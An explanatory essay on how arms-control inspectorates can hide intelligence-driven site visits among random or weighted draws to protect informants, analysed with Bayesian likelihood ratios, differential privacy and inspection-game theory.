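# Random and routine inspection selection as cover for intelligence-driven inspections

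## What does a choice of inspection site reveal?

Arms-control agreements often give an international inspectorate the right to visit factories, laboratories and stores, so that other states need not take a government's word for what happens there. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out these visits under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does so for civil nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors choose many sites by timetable or at random. They choose others because of a tip, meaning secret information that points to a particular site, activity or capability. The inspected state may then work out that somebody informed on it. Cover is an innocent explanation for the choice that leaves the state unsure whether there was a tip. A random draw from a fixed list of sites is an obvious candidate.

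Suppose a state has reported 100 chemical plants to the inspectorate and secretly makes an ingredient of nerve gas at plant 37. An informant tells a foreign intelligence service, which tells the inspectorate, and inspectors ask to see plant 37. The state's own officials, unlike a newspaper reader, know that the other 99 plants are clean and that a random pick had only a 1 in 100 chance of landing on plant 37, so they will suspect a leak at once. An innocent state would have much less evidence of a leak, so the inference comes most easily to the government from which the inspectors most want to hide their source.

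### Kinds of inspection

How suspicious those officials should be depends on the type of inspection. A declared site is one the state has reported under the agreement; any other site is undeclared. A routine inspection follows standing rules and needs no accusation. A challenge inspection takes place at the request of a state that suspects another of a violation. An unannounced inspection gives the state no advance notice, and a random inspection has a target chosen by random draw. These labels overlap, since a routine inspection can be both random and unannounced. SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, a chapter of a 1985 book on verification, describes chemical weapons negotiations in which "random" was used more loosely to mean an agreed number of visits in an irregular pattern with little warning. That sense concerns when inspectors come more than where they go.

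The chapter argues that routine visits are politically easier to accept because they carry no accusation and keep foreigners to a limited number of known sites. Random visits could in principle reach undeclared sites too, but SIPRI thought it highly unrealistic to imagine hundreds of foreign inspectors searching random factories without good reason to expect to find something. If SIPRI is right, inspectors can pass off an intelligence-driven visit as random only at a declared site.

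*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (Lippitz and Strait, 1989) drew the same inference from the word "suspect", since calling a site "suspect" admits that some other source prompted the visit. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, for example, United Nations inspectors had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, to trigger a site visit, according to the Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992). Iraqi officials who saw a team arrive at an unlisted building could guess what had prompted the visit.

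### The clues in a request

A state requesting a chemical challenge inspection must specify the exact site. Under the treaty rules reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, it supplies a site diagram with coordinates, to the nearest second of arc if possible (about 31 metres north to south), and marks the perimeter it wants as precisely as it can. The inspected state receives the location at least 12 hours before the team is due at the point of entry, and may take up to 108 hours after the team arrives to give access. Even with the minimum notice, it can have five days between learning the location and admitting the inspectors.

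Each request inspectors make after naming the site further narrows down what could have prompted the inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes an expert workshop on a fictional country, whose invented evidence illustrates the problem, although the participants did not use it for that purpose. In the scenario, a doctor had met a worker who spoke of gas weapons at a chemical complex. In an intercepted telephone call, two plant managers argued about a shortage of ingredients for a Ministry of Defence order. Overhead infrared images showed abnormal activity at night.

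Inspectors who act on intelligence can reveal its source by what they ask for. If they ask to come after dark, the managers may suspect satellite surveillance. If they go straight to the purchase records for one ingredient, the managers may remember discussing it on the phone. A request to interview the staff of a single workshop suggests that somebody from that workshop has talked. The date can also be a clue. A visit two days after a delivery, or a week after an engineer defected, may lead the state to connect the two events.

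A challenge inspection lasts 84 hours, and the OPCW's staff estimated that a team could collect and analyse no more than five to seven samples on site in that time. Inspectors therefore have to choose carefully where to take each swab, and they do so in front of an escort. Tucker's participants advised the team to prepare a "hit list" of buildings, specific for the first day and vaguer for later ones, and to preserve surprise throughout the visit. The treaty makes surprise harder to preserve because it requires the team to write an initial plan naming the areas it wants to enter and show it to its hosts.

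A challenge request must also set out the suspected violation and, in the treaty's words, "all appropriate information" behind the concern. The workshop's participants took this to mean that the requesting government need not reveal its sources and could rely on press reports. They also expected anything that reached the OPCW's Executive Council, its governing body of 41 states, to leak. Asking the suspected state for clarification first is more courteous, but the question alone could prompt a violator to remove the evidence.

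National law can require more. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, if the government does not get consent for a challenge inspection on American soil, it must first obtain a criminal search warrant. The warrant requires probable cause and a particular description of the place and of what is to be searched or seized.

Governments sometimes hold specific information but never use it to request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) reports that Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if it knew enough about Syria's chemical weapons facilities to fire missiles at them. Protecting sources is one possible reason. Tucker lists it, along with politics and the fear of a retaliatory inspection, among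 the influences on any such request. Routine visits appeal as cover mainly because they require no stated suspicion.

### What the state can do with the clues

The most urgent response is to move the work. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors’ Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992) described how a United Nations team sat in a Baghdad hotel for three days, barred from a military site it had come to see. Meanwhile, an American satellite filmed dozens of giant discs emerging from under the desert dunes as Iraq dug up hidden equipment and moved it.

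Hunting for the informant takes longer and can do more lasting harm. If 300 people work at plant 37 but only 12 have ever entered its back laboratory, inspectors who go straight there cut the list of suspects from 300 to 12. Security officers can then check which of the 12 have travelled or have relatives abroad. They can also give each suspect a slightly different false detail and see which one the inspectors act on. If the officers instead suspect that their calls are being intercepted, they can replace telephones with couriers, and the intelligence service then loses that channel for its other cases too.

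A government benefits from knowing what inspectors know, even if it isn't moving anything to hide it. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarming Iraq* describes an Iraqi strategy of "cheat and retreat", in which Baghdad admitted only what the inspectors had already found out. A government that follows this strategy has to keep estimating what the inspectors know, and it can do so from their requests. It can also learn from the visits they don't make. If inspectors spend a week next door to plant 37 and never ask to see it, its managers have some reason to think the inspectors don't suspect it.

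Lost tips are hard to replace. By mid-1992, according to The Washington Post, Iraqi concealment had grown and leads had dried up; one United Nations official said he would send a team every week if he knew where to send it. At a later inspectorate for Iraq, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission, only the chairman and the officer in charge of intelligence received incoming intelligence before any of it passed to operations, the Washington Institute reported. Such a rule can stop a leak inside the inspectorate, but the host still sees which site the inspectors visit.

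### Three ways to create cover

In the earlier example of 100 plants, an inspectorate that makes ten visits a year has at least three ways to hide its interest in plant 37.

The inspectorate could insert the plant into a list said to be random. Suppose an official draws nine plants at random and adds plant 37 by hand, and the inspectorate announces that all ten were drawn. Plant 37 is certain to be inspected, but the announcement is false, and the deception works only as long as the state cannot check how the draw was done. If the state caught the inspectorate in one such lie, it and every other member of the agreement would have grounds to distrust every earlier and later draw.

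With a weighted draw, the inspectorate does not have to lie. Some plants are more likely to be drawn than others; plant 37 might get ten tickets, for example, and every other plant one. The inspectorate can truthfully say that chance chose the site, provided that it keeps the weights secret or has an innocent reason for them. The OPCW already weights its draws for some chemical plants, using a published scoring method that leaves out states' own suspicions. Under a scheme in OPCW (2011), 85 per cent of these inspections would go to the highest-scoring third of plants. The drawback of a weighted draw is that the inspectors may still miss the plant they want to visit. Ten tickets raise plant 37's chance of a visit during the year from 10 per cent to only about 63 per cent.

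Or the inspectorate could go to plant 37 and add visits to plants that nobody suspects. The visit to plant 37 is then certain, and the inspectorate need not mention chance. But the added visits use up budget and burden innocent plants. Nine of the ten visits are largely for show, although they may still catch something by luck. This method also needs rules that let inspectors choose sites without giving reasons.

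With any of the three, inspectors can still reveal their real target by how they behave on site. If they spend two hours at each of nine plants and three days at the tenth, or ask for purchase records only at the tenth, the state can tell which visit mattered. To maintain the cover, inspectors need to ask the same routine questions, stay as long, and use the same equipment at every plant. This is expensive, and it requires them to feign interest in plants they have no particular reason to inspect.

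### Cover and the usual reasons for random selection

Inspectorates and their advisers have other reasons for using chance, including efficiency and fairness. In *A Scheme for Randomized Inspections*, Lu and Teichmann, two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory, proposed a method that meets set detection requirements while using inspectors' time more efficiently and disturbing the plant less. Slides by Gulay and Forman, two OPCW officials, list equal probability for states as an early aim of that organisation's selection and better targeting as a later one.

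Deterrence is the reason with the most developed theory. Lippitz and Strait model a state that compares the expected value of complying with that of cheating. Let x be the probability that the inspector responds if the state cheats, and y the probability that the inspector leaves it alone if it complies. Set the value of undetected cheating at 1 and that of a false accusation at 0, with accepted compliance worth V3 and detected cheating worth V2. The state complies as long as

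yV3 > xV2 + (1 − x).

In an invented example with V3 = 0.6, V2 = 0.2 and y = 0.95, compliance is worth 0.57. If the inspector catches half of all cheating (x = 0.5), cheating is worth 0.60 and the state cheats. If the inspector catches 60% (x = 0.6), cheating is worth only 0.52 and the state complies. In this model, inspections deter cheating by raising the odds of detection or by making cheating less rewarding.

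The inequality leaves out what the state learns from a visit. A single random draw can deter the state by keeping it unsure beforehand where inspectors will go, and provide cover by keeping it unsure afterwards why they came. But the two aims can conflict. An inspectorate that wants to deter may be glad for a government to believe that informants are everywhere and that tips lead to visits, while one that wants cover would rather the government think plant 37 was chosen by chance. A visit that catches one violation but exposes the informant raises x this year and lowers it in later years, and a one-off comparison doesn't count that later loss.

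Random selection already has a place in challenge inspections, where it mainly protects the host. In Tucker's fictional scenario, the inspected state offers access to five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, drawn at random to protect confidential government work. If only one room held evidence of a violation, the inspectors would miss it two times in three. Several participants wanted the inspectors to walk through with all the doors open and then pick their five, which would find more but would also show the host which rooms interested them. The treaty text that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces is closer to this proposal because, despite the name "random selective access", it lets inspectors choose the buildings and limits only how many.

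No official, inspector or scholar appears to have explicitly proposed using random selection as cover for inspections based on tips. Edward Ifft, a former deputy director of the US On-Site Inspection Agency, came closest. In the Arms Control Association's *Iraq and the Value of On-Site Inspections*, he argued that states should be able to help inspectors know where to look "while protecting sensitive sources and methods", but he did not say how.

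The Chemical Weapons Convention may legally allow intelligence to guide routine inspections. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1994), the US executive branch maintained that states could supply information for routine inspections as well as challenge inspections, but conceded that no formal mechanism existed for passing it on. The committee worried that the OPCW might not accept such information, because the treaty bars OPCW staff from taking instructions from governments and some countries feared Western control of the inspectors.

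## How much does a random draw hide?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to put a number on cover. It is easiest to use with odds, where a 10% chance becomes odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. After a visit, the state's odds that the inspectorate has a tip about the site are

odds after the visit = odds before the visit × P(visit | tip) / P(visit | no tip),

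where P(visit | tip) is the probability of a visit if the inspectorate has a tip. The fraction is the likelihood ratio: how many times likelier a visit is with a tip than without one. At a ratio of 1 the visit tells the state nothing, and the cover is perfect. The inspectorate has no control over what the state believed beforehand, but it sets both of the probabilities in the ratio.

### One visit to plant 37

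In the earlier example, a state has 100 declared plants and secret production at plant 37. Suppose its officials think there is a 10% chance that the inspectorate has a tip about the plant. The inspectorate makes ten visits a year. Without a tip, it draws all ten at random, so plant 37 has a 10% chance of a visit. With a tip, it always visits plant 37 and draws the other nine at random. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.10 = 10, so a visit to plant 37 raises the odds of a tip from 1/9 to 10/9, and the officials now put the chance of a tip at about 53%.

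The result depends heavily on how often inspectors would have come anyway. If the inspectorate makes only one visit a year, a random draw has a 1% chance of picking plant 37, so the ratio is 100 and belief rises to 92%. With 50 visits a year, the ratio is 2 and belief rises to only 18%.

The inspectorate can also lower the ratio by acting on the tip less reliably. If a tip triples the plant's chance of a visit from 10% to 30%, the ratio is 3 and a visit raises belief to 25%, but the inspectors have a 70% chance of missing the plant in any given year. The weighted draw that gives plant 37 ten tickets falls in between. It reaches the plant about 63% of the time, for a ratio of 6.3 and a belief of 41%.

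The starting belief also matters, because a government that already suspects an informant will take almost any visit as confirmation. At a ratio of 10, officials who start at 1% end at 9%, and those who start at 50% end at 91%.

### Why the violator learns most

An outsider who sees the same ten visits learns much less. A journalist, for example, might also think there is a 10% chance of a tip but have no idea which plant it would concern. If there was a tip, the inspectorate chose one of the ten plants deliberately and nine by chance. If there was none, it chose all ten by chance. Since the journalist thinks a tip is equally likely to concern any plant, every possible list of ten is as likely with a tip as without one. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so the journalist still thinks the chance of a tip is 10%.

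The ratio is still 10 for the violator's officials, who look only at whether inspectors came to plant 37. A statistician could find the full list of visits consistent with chance, but that would not help the informant.

Data privacy researchers plan for a similarly well-informed opponent. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (Sørensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an adversary who knows every participant in a dataset except one, because a limit that holds against that adversary holds against any other. By the same logic, an inspectorate should calculate its cover from what the violator knows, even though most of its audience knows less.

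The inspectorate should also assume that the violator knows its rules. Even if the state knows that a tip triples a plant's chance of a visit, it can still be only 25% sure after a visit that there was a tip. But the inspectorate must keep secret whether it tripled plant 37's chance this year, because otherwise the state could learn of the tip before any inspector arrived.

### Repeated visits and quiet years

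Each further visit multiplies the odds again, so cover that looks adequate for one visit can be nearly useless after two. If inspectors who always act on a tip come to plant 37 two years running, the combined ratio is 10 × 10 = 100 and belief reaches about 92%. A third annual visit raises it to 99%.

This calculation assumes that each year's draw is independent and that the inspectorate keeps acting on the same tip. The inspectorate could instead disregard a tip after one visit and return plant 37 to the ordinary draw. A second visit would then be equally likely with or without the original tip, and belief would stay at 53%. Richter and Kusner (2026), in *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers*, include this reset in their model of audits that follow employees' reports, and find that it stops the leak from growing over time under a simple random scheme. But inspectors who find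 nothing on the first visit and still trust their informant have good reason to go back, and the reset would stop them from using the tip to do so.

A state can also learn from years without a visit. If it knows that the inspectorate always acts on a tip, a year without a visit proves that there was no tip. If a tip only triples the chance of a visit, a quiet year lowers the state's estimate of the probability that there was a tip from 10% to 8%. One visit and two quiet years put the estimate at 17%, compared with 25% after the visit alone. If there is a tip, the inspectors have a 66% chance of reaching the plant at least once in those three years. A weighted draw therefore works better for a tip that will still be useful in three years than for one about a shipment next week.

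### Sites outside the draw

Random selection provides no cover for a visit to an undeclared site. A draw from declared sites cannot pick it, so P(visit | no tip) is zero and the likelihood ratio is infinite. Unless the officials had completely ruled out a tip, one visit makes them certain there was one. More random visits to declared sites would not change this, because they don't make a visit to the undeclared site any more likely.

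One such place was a scientist's home in Iraq. According to *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, a section of the UK Iraq Inquiry's report, inspectors in early 2003 were receptive to British advice on possible targets. Their finds included rocket warheads associated with chemical weapons at an ammunition depot and, on the same day, nuclear-related documents hidden at the scientist's home. An ammunition depot might be on an inspectorate's list of sites to draw from. Whatever led the inspectors to the scientist's home, it could not have been a draw from declared sites.

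Suppose the agreement let the inspectorate widen its list to 10,000 buildings, declared or not, and it still made ten visits a year. Each building would have a 0.1% chance of a visit, the ratio would be 1,000, and belief after a visit would be 99%. To give every building the 10% chance that plant 37 had, the inspectorate would need to make 1,000 visits a year. This supports SIPRI's doubt that random visits to undeclared factories could be practical. A visit to an undeclared site needs some other cover, such as a newspaper report or a commercial satellite photograph that could have prompted it.

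### Clues that undo the draw

A good draw covers only the choice of site. Suppose plant 37 has 20 rooms and the secret work takes place in one of them. Inspectors without a tip would start in that room one time in 20, while inspectors with a precise tip might go straight there. Starting there has a likelihood ratio of 20, which multiplies the ratio for the visit itself. If the visit has a ratio of 10, the choice of room raises belief in a tip from 53% to 96%. Even under the tripling rule, which leaves the inspectorate with a 70% chance of missing the plant, it raises that belief from 25% to 87%. Richter and Kusner similarly warn that their privacy guarantee for audits covers the choice of target and does not protect an informant if the audit's scope is too narrow.

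A quick return visit can be just as revealing. If the inspectorate puts every plant back on the list after each visit, the next draw has a 1 in 100 chance of picking the same plant. If inspectors with a tip would certainly return, an immediate return is 100 times as likely with a tip as under the random draw. If the inspectorate instead leaves visited plants off the list until the following year, the draw cannot explain an earlier return. The inspectors then need an ordinary reason to return, such as a gap in the plant's records that they noted in front of their hosts.

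Acting on several tips can also reveal a leak, even if each visit looks innocent by itself. Suppose the state hides forbidden work at five of its 100 plants. Ten random visits a year would reach three or more of the five only about once in 150 years. If inspectors reach three in a single year, the state has reason to suspect a leak. It can make this comparison only because it knows which five plants hide the work.

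An unusual hit rate can provoke a response even if the other side never identifies its cause. A lecture at King's College London (1992) described how, in 1941, decrypted Italian messages helped British forces find the ships supplying Erwin Rommel, the German commander in North Africa. The share of ships sunk rose from 20% to 50%. The losses forced Germany to send more aircraft and submarines to the Mediterranean, which cancelled out the value of the shipping decrypts. A violator who loses several sites in a year might likewise move the rest without finding the informant.

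### The price in inspections

The definition of the likelihood ratio also gives the price of cover:

P(visit | tip) = likelihood ratio × P(visit | no tip).

An inspectorate that makes ten visits a year and wants a ratio of no more than 3 can therefore reach the site it has a tip about at most 30% of the time. To be certain of reaching it at the same ratio, it must visit at least a third of all plants, which means adding 24 visits a year as cover, for a total of 34. The table shows the trade-off for an inspectorate that always acts on a tip, when the state starts with a belief of 10%.

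| Visits a year to 100 plants | Likelihood ratio | State's belief after a visit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 92% |
| 10 | 10 | 53% |
| 20 | 5 | 36% |
| 34 | 2.9 | 25% |
| 50 | 2 | 18% |
| 100 | 1 | 10% |

The first few extra visits lower belief the most. Going from one visit to ten lowers it by 39 percentage points, while going from 50 to 100 lowers it by only eight. The number of visits needed also grows with the list. If the state had 1,000 plants, a ratio of 3 would take 334 visits. An inspectorate that already visits some kinds of plant more often, for reasons it can publish, has better cover for intelligence-driven inspections of those plants without making more visits. These figures don't account for the fact that a violator might respond to such a pattern by moving its work elsewhere.

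How much cover the inspectorate needs depends on how strongly the state must suspect a tip before it acts. In an example from *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026), an eavesdropper receives a yes-or-no signal that the sender sometimes flips at random. The signal changes her decision, and so is useful to her, only if the sender flips fewer than 3 signals in 13. Suppose plant 37's managers would move their equipment only if they thought a tip more likely than not. Twelve visits a year would then be enough, because a visit would raise their estimate of the chance of a tip to only 48%. If they would move it at 20%, the inspectorate would need 45 visits a year. The inspectorate will rarely know the managers' threshold, and a government with a great deal to lose may act on a small suspicion.

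Teaching History with 100 Objects' *enigma cipher machine* explains that during the Second World War, the Allies sometimes had to invent cover stories before they could act on decrypted German messages. Without a story in time, they could not use the intelligence.

### The same ratio in surveys and data privacy

Statisticians have long used the likelihood ratio to protect people who answer embarrassing questions. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed giving each survey respondent a spinner that points to "A" with probability p and to "B" otherwise, where group A has the sensitive trait. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. The answer reveals the person's group if p = 1 but nothing about it if p = 0.5. At p = 0.75, a member of group A says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so a yes has a likelihood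 ratio of 3, the same as for a visit under the tripling rule.

Warner also calculated that if half the population belongs to group A, a survey with p = 0.75 needs about 400 people to match the precision of a direct survey of 100, assuming that everyone tells the truth in both. At p = 0.6, the ratio of p to 1 − p falls to 1.5, and Warner's formula gives a required sample of 2,500 people.

QuantEcon's *Expected Utilities of Random Responses*, a lecture for economists, recounts that Leysieffer and Warner later called the ratio a measure of "jeopardy". They showed that, if a "no" puts nobody in jeopardy, an efficient survey has every member of group A say yes and relies on other people's yeses for cover. Similarly, an inspectorate would visit whenever it has a tip and get all its cover from random visits. That makes sense if it only wants to hide the tips it has, but less sense if it also wants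 violators to stay worried, because an unvisited violator then knows that nobody has informed on it.

Differential privacy, a newer standard, limits what every outcome can reveal, including a quiet year. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In its basic form, changing one person's record can alter the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718 and a smaller ε means more privacy. A maximum ratio of 3 corresponds to an ε of about 1.1, and a maximum of 10 to about 2.3. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) notes that the guarantee holds even against an adversary who knows the method completely.

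The tripling rule meets the standard at a factor of 3. A rule of always acting on a tip cannot meet it at any factor, because a year without an inspection is then possible only if there was no tip.

*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to choosing whom to investigate. Its algorithm searches a social network for hidden members of a target group, such as terrorists. It follows links from known members and, when those run out, ranks everyone else by closeness to the members already found, adding random noise to the ranking. Anyone who later sees which targets it found can learn little about the contacts of protected people, who might include informants.

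Kearns and colleagues tested the algorithm on a network of 235,710 film actors, with artificially generated targets. When most targets belonged to one large cluster, the private search found almost as many as an ordinary search, and the factor e^ε levelled off at around 1.17. When the targets were spread over several clusters, the gap between the two searches was wider. They point out that investigating everybody would give perfect privacy but require the most investigations, as in the last row of the table. An inspectorate with a tip about a single plant has no large cluster to follow, so their best result is only partly encouraging for it.

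Richter and Kusner's problem is much closer to that of arms inspectors. An organisation, which might be an AI developer, sees whom an auditor chooses to audit and tries to infer whether one of its employees filed a report. Richter and Kusner limit how much a report can change the probability of each choice, using the difference δ between the probabilities with and without a report instead of their ratio. In their first, simple scheme, the auditor sometimes picks a target at random and otherwise picks the one with the most reports. With 100 possible targets and δ = 0.1, their theorem requires about 90% of picks to be random. The auditor then picks a given target 11% of the time if it is the subject of the only report, compared with 1% if there are no reports.

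On average, the organisation learns very little from the auditor's choices. If it starts out believing there is a 10% chance that somebody filed a report, seeing those choices improves the accuracy of its best guess by at most one percentage point. But an actual visit has a likelihood ratio of 11, which raises that belief from 10% to 55%. QuantEcon criticises an older survey measure for a similar weakness. The measure can make a method look safe because the revealing answer is rare, even though anyone who gives that answer is completely exposed. For an informant who faces prison or worse, the likelihood ratio of an actual visit is a better guide to the risk than the average.

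Richter and Kusner's preferred method adds random noise to the number of reports about each target and then picks the target with the highest total. In their simulations, it performed almost as well as an auditor who always follows the reports, provided that one target had many more reports than the rest. At δ = 0.1, the noise had a standard deviation of more than six reports. Sixty complaints about one plant would usually stand out, but a single informant's report would barely change the plant's chance of a visit.

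## How far should an inspector act on a secret tip?

How much cover an inspectorate should use depends on how a violator would respond, as well as on what the inspectorate gives up for it. Game theorists study that response with a model called the inspection game. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines it as a game in which an inspector checks whether another party is keeping to a legal obligation that it may have an interest in breaking. According to Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, the inspector's strategy ideally persuades the other party to comply. Failing that, the inspector wants to detect a violation as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability.

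### Why inspectors randomize even without a tip

Suppose a state could hide forbidden work in either of two plants, and inspectors can visit only one a month. A month of undetected work is worth 3 to the state at the large plant and 1 at the small one, and detected work is worth nothing. If the inspectors always visit the large plant, the state works at the small one and gains 1 every month. If they visit the large plant three months in four, at random, the state can expect to gain 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 a month at the large plant or 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 at the small one. Any other frequency would let it gain more at one of the plants. The inspectors' best strategy is therefore a weighted draw, and they can publish the reason for the weights because it does not depend on intelligence.

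Random selection is not always the most efficient way to allocate inspections. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004) considered an inspector who divides a fixed amount of effort between two parties and may miss violations. If each extra unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the last, the inspector should concentrate on one party chosen at random. If each extra unit adds less, the inspector should divide the effort evenly.

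For example, suppose there are two parties, and an inspectorate catches a violation 25% of the time with half its effort and every time with all of it. Concentrating on one party at random gives each a 50% chance of being caught, while an even split gives 25%. If half the effort catches 70% of violations, the even split is better. The choice between them also affects cover. Concentrating at random provides some cover as a side effect. Under an even split, everybody is visited, so a visit doesn't reveal a tip, but the tip may still show in how hard the inspectors look.

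An inspector can also gain by announcing its strategy. Kilgour and Brams (1992), in *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control*, found that if both sides choose at the same time, the state is not certain to comply in any equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side wants to change alone). If compliance were certain, the inspector would not bother to inspect, and the state would then cheat. But an inspector that announces its strategy and credibly commits to it can deter cheating with certainty if its chance of detecting a violation is above a threshold. Bernhard von Stengel, a mathematician at the London School of Economics, reached a similar result for a limited number of inspections spread over a longer period, though there the commitment works only while some inspections remain.

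In all these games, the inspector has no secret information about where the violation is. Once the inspector has a tip, each choice of site both uses that information and reveals some of it.

### Aumann and Maschler's answer

The main theory of that trade-off came out of arms control. In the early 1960s the economist Oskar Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn founded Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton that began working for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1964. The mathematician Michael Maschler worked on its first project for the agency, on inspection. Robert Aumann, who later won a Nobel prize for work on game theory, worked on a second project in 1965, on the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union.

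In *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart 2005), Aumann recalled that neither superpower knew how many weapons the other had, and that a proposal in one round of talks could reveal something that mattered in the next. He and Maschler, later joined by Richard Stearns, modelled the talks as a repeated game with incomplete information, in which the same contest is played repeatedly and one side knows something about it that the other does not. Aumann summed up the main finding of their 1966 to 1968 reports, which MIT Press published in 1995, as "in the long run, you cannot use information without revealing it".

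Renault (2008), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a simple example with two payoff matrices that can be read as an inspection problem. A state has two plants, A and B, and runs its secret work at one of them each month. Inspectors can visit one plant a month. An informant at one plant has told them where to take a swab; at the other plant they would find nothing. The state knows there is an informant and thinks the informant is equally likely to be at A or B. It sees which plant the inspectors visit but never learns the swab results. The inspectors score 1 if they visit the informant's plant while the secret work is going on there.

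| Inspectors visit | Informant at A, work at A | Informant at A, work at B | Informant at B, work at A | Informant at B, work at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plant B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If inspectors use the tip openly, they go to the informant's plant every month. In the first month they have an even chance of finding work there. After that the state knows where the informant is and permanently moves the work to the other plant, so the inspectors' long-run average is 0.

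Inspectors who ignore the tip choose a plant by coin toss each month, so they visit the informant's plant half the time. Wherever the state is working, there is an even chance that the informant is there too, so the inspectors average 1/4 a month for as long as the game lasts. They do worse if they act partly on the tip. If their visits make the state 75% sure that the informant is at A, and they reveal nothing more after that, the state can hold their average to 3/16 a month.

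How much the inspectors gain from acting on the tip depends on how long the game lasts. Over one month, using the tip yields 1/2 and ignoring it yields 1/4. Over two months, both plans yield 1/2 in total, but the inspectors can get 3/4 by tossing a coin in the first month and going to the informant's plant in the second, because the state learns where the informant is only when it is too late to move the work. Over a year, tossing a coin each month until December and then using the tip yields 3.25, compared with 3 for ignoring it throughout and 0.5 for using it from January.

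Sylvain Sorin, reviewing the 1995 book, gives a general limit on such gains. Over n rounds, the informed side's average score can exceed its long-run value by at most C/√n, where C is a constant that depends on the game. Quadrupling the number of rounds halves this limit.

If the 1s in the table become −1s, the advice reverses. Suppose one plant leaks toxic gas when it is running, and the inspectors lose 1 whenever they visit it while it runs. They learn from the tip which plant it is, but the state doesn't know. They should visit the other plant every month. The state will soon work out which plant they are avoiding, but it cannot use that knowledge against them, so they score 0, the best possible result. If they tossed a coin to hide the tip, they would lose an average of 1/4 a month.

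### The concavification theorem

Aumann and Maschler's theorem covers both examples and everything in between, provided that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Let p be the state's belief that the informant is at A (or that A is the leaking plant), and let u(p) be the score per round that the inspectors could guarantee if they took no notice of their tip. In the first example, u(p) = p(1 − p). In the second, u(p) = −p(1 − p). The theorem gives the inspectors' long-run score as

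v(p) = cav u(p) = max Σ λₛ u(pₛ), where λₛ ≥ 0, Σ λₛ = 1 and Σ λₛ pₛ = p.

Here cav u, the "concavification" of u, is the smallest concave function that never falls below u. Each pₛ is a belief the state might hold after watching the inspectors, and λₛ is the probability that it ends up with that belief. Because the state updates by Bayes' rule, these beliefs must average to p. The inspectors can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition by choosing how strongly their visits depend on the tip.

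On a graph, the inspectors can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the curve u. The curve p(1 − p) is a dome, so every such line runs below it and the inspectors should reveal nothing. The curve −p(1 − p) is a bowl, and the line joining its two ends runs above it, so they should reveal everything.

The inspectors can't do better in the long run because each shift in the state's belief uses up some of the remaining uncertainty, so the belief can't keep shifting forever. Once it has almost settled, the inspectors must be behaving in nearly the same way whatever their tip was, and they can then get no more than u at that belief.

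Some curves have more than one peak, and the best policy is then to reveal a little. In another of Renault's examples, the uninformed side has one response suited to each of two possible situations and a hedge for when it cannot tell them apart. Starting from even odds, full disclosure and complete secrecy both earn the informed side 0. It earns 1 a round if it picks one of two moves at random at the start, with each move three times as likely in one situation as in the other, and then repeats that move forever. Its opponent ends up 75% sure of the situation, which is too sure for the hedge to work but not sure enough for either of the other responses. The likelihood ratio is 3, the same as when a tip triples plant 37's chance of a visit.

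Whether an inspectorate should hide its tips therefore depends on what the state could do with them. Inspectors have more reason to hide a tip when the state can easily move the prohibited work, as in the first example. If the work depends on a reactor that the state cannot move, the state can do less with the tip, so the inspectors have less reason to hide it, except to protect their source.

The theory also allows for actions that the other side can't see. Sorin points out that a player can then conceal information without ignoring it, and that only concealment matters. For example, inspectors could take the same swabs at every plant and have their own laboratory test only those from plant 37 for one rare chemical. As long as the state never learns which tests the laboratory ran, the inspectors can use the tip fully at that stage without revealing anything.

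### Will the informant speak at all?

Aumann and Maschler's inspectors already have their information. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models an earlier stage, when the suspect can frighten the informant into silence. In its game, an agent may misbehave, a monitor may report it, and a principal wants to use the reports to decide when to intervene. The agent can credibly threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes.

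| Whistleblowing model | Inspection |
|---|---|
| Principal | Inspectorate |
| Agent | Inspected state |
| Monitor | Potential informant at plant 37 |
| Message | Tip |
| Intervention | Visit to plant 37 |
| Retaliation | Dismissal, arrest or worse |
| Garbling | Some visits without a tip, and some tips without a visit |

The more closely interventions follow reports, the more the agent can learn from an intervention about who reported it, and the better it can target its threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal who responds too readily to reports stops receiving information. A successful policy has to garble the reports by sometimes intervening without one and sometimes not intervening after receiving one.

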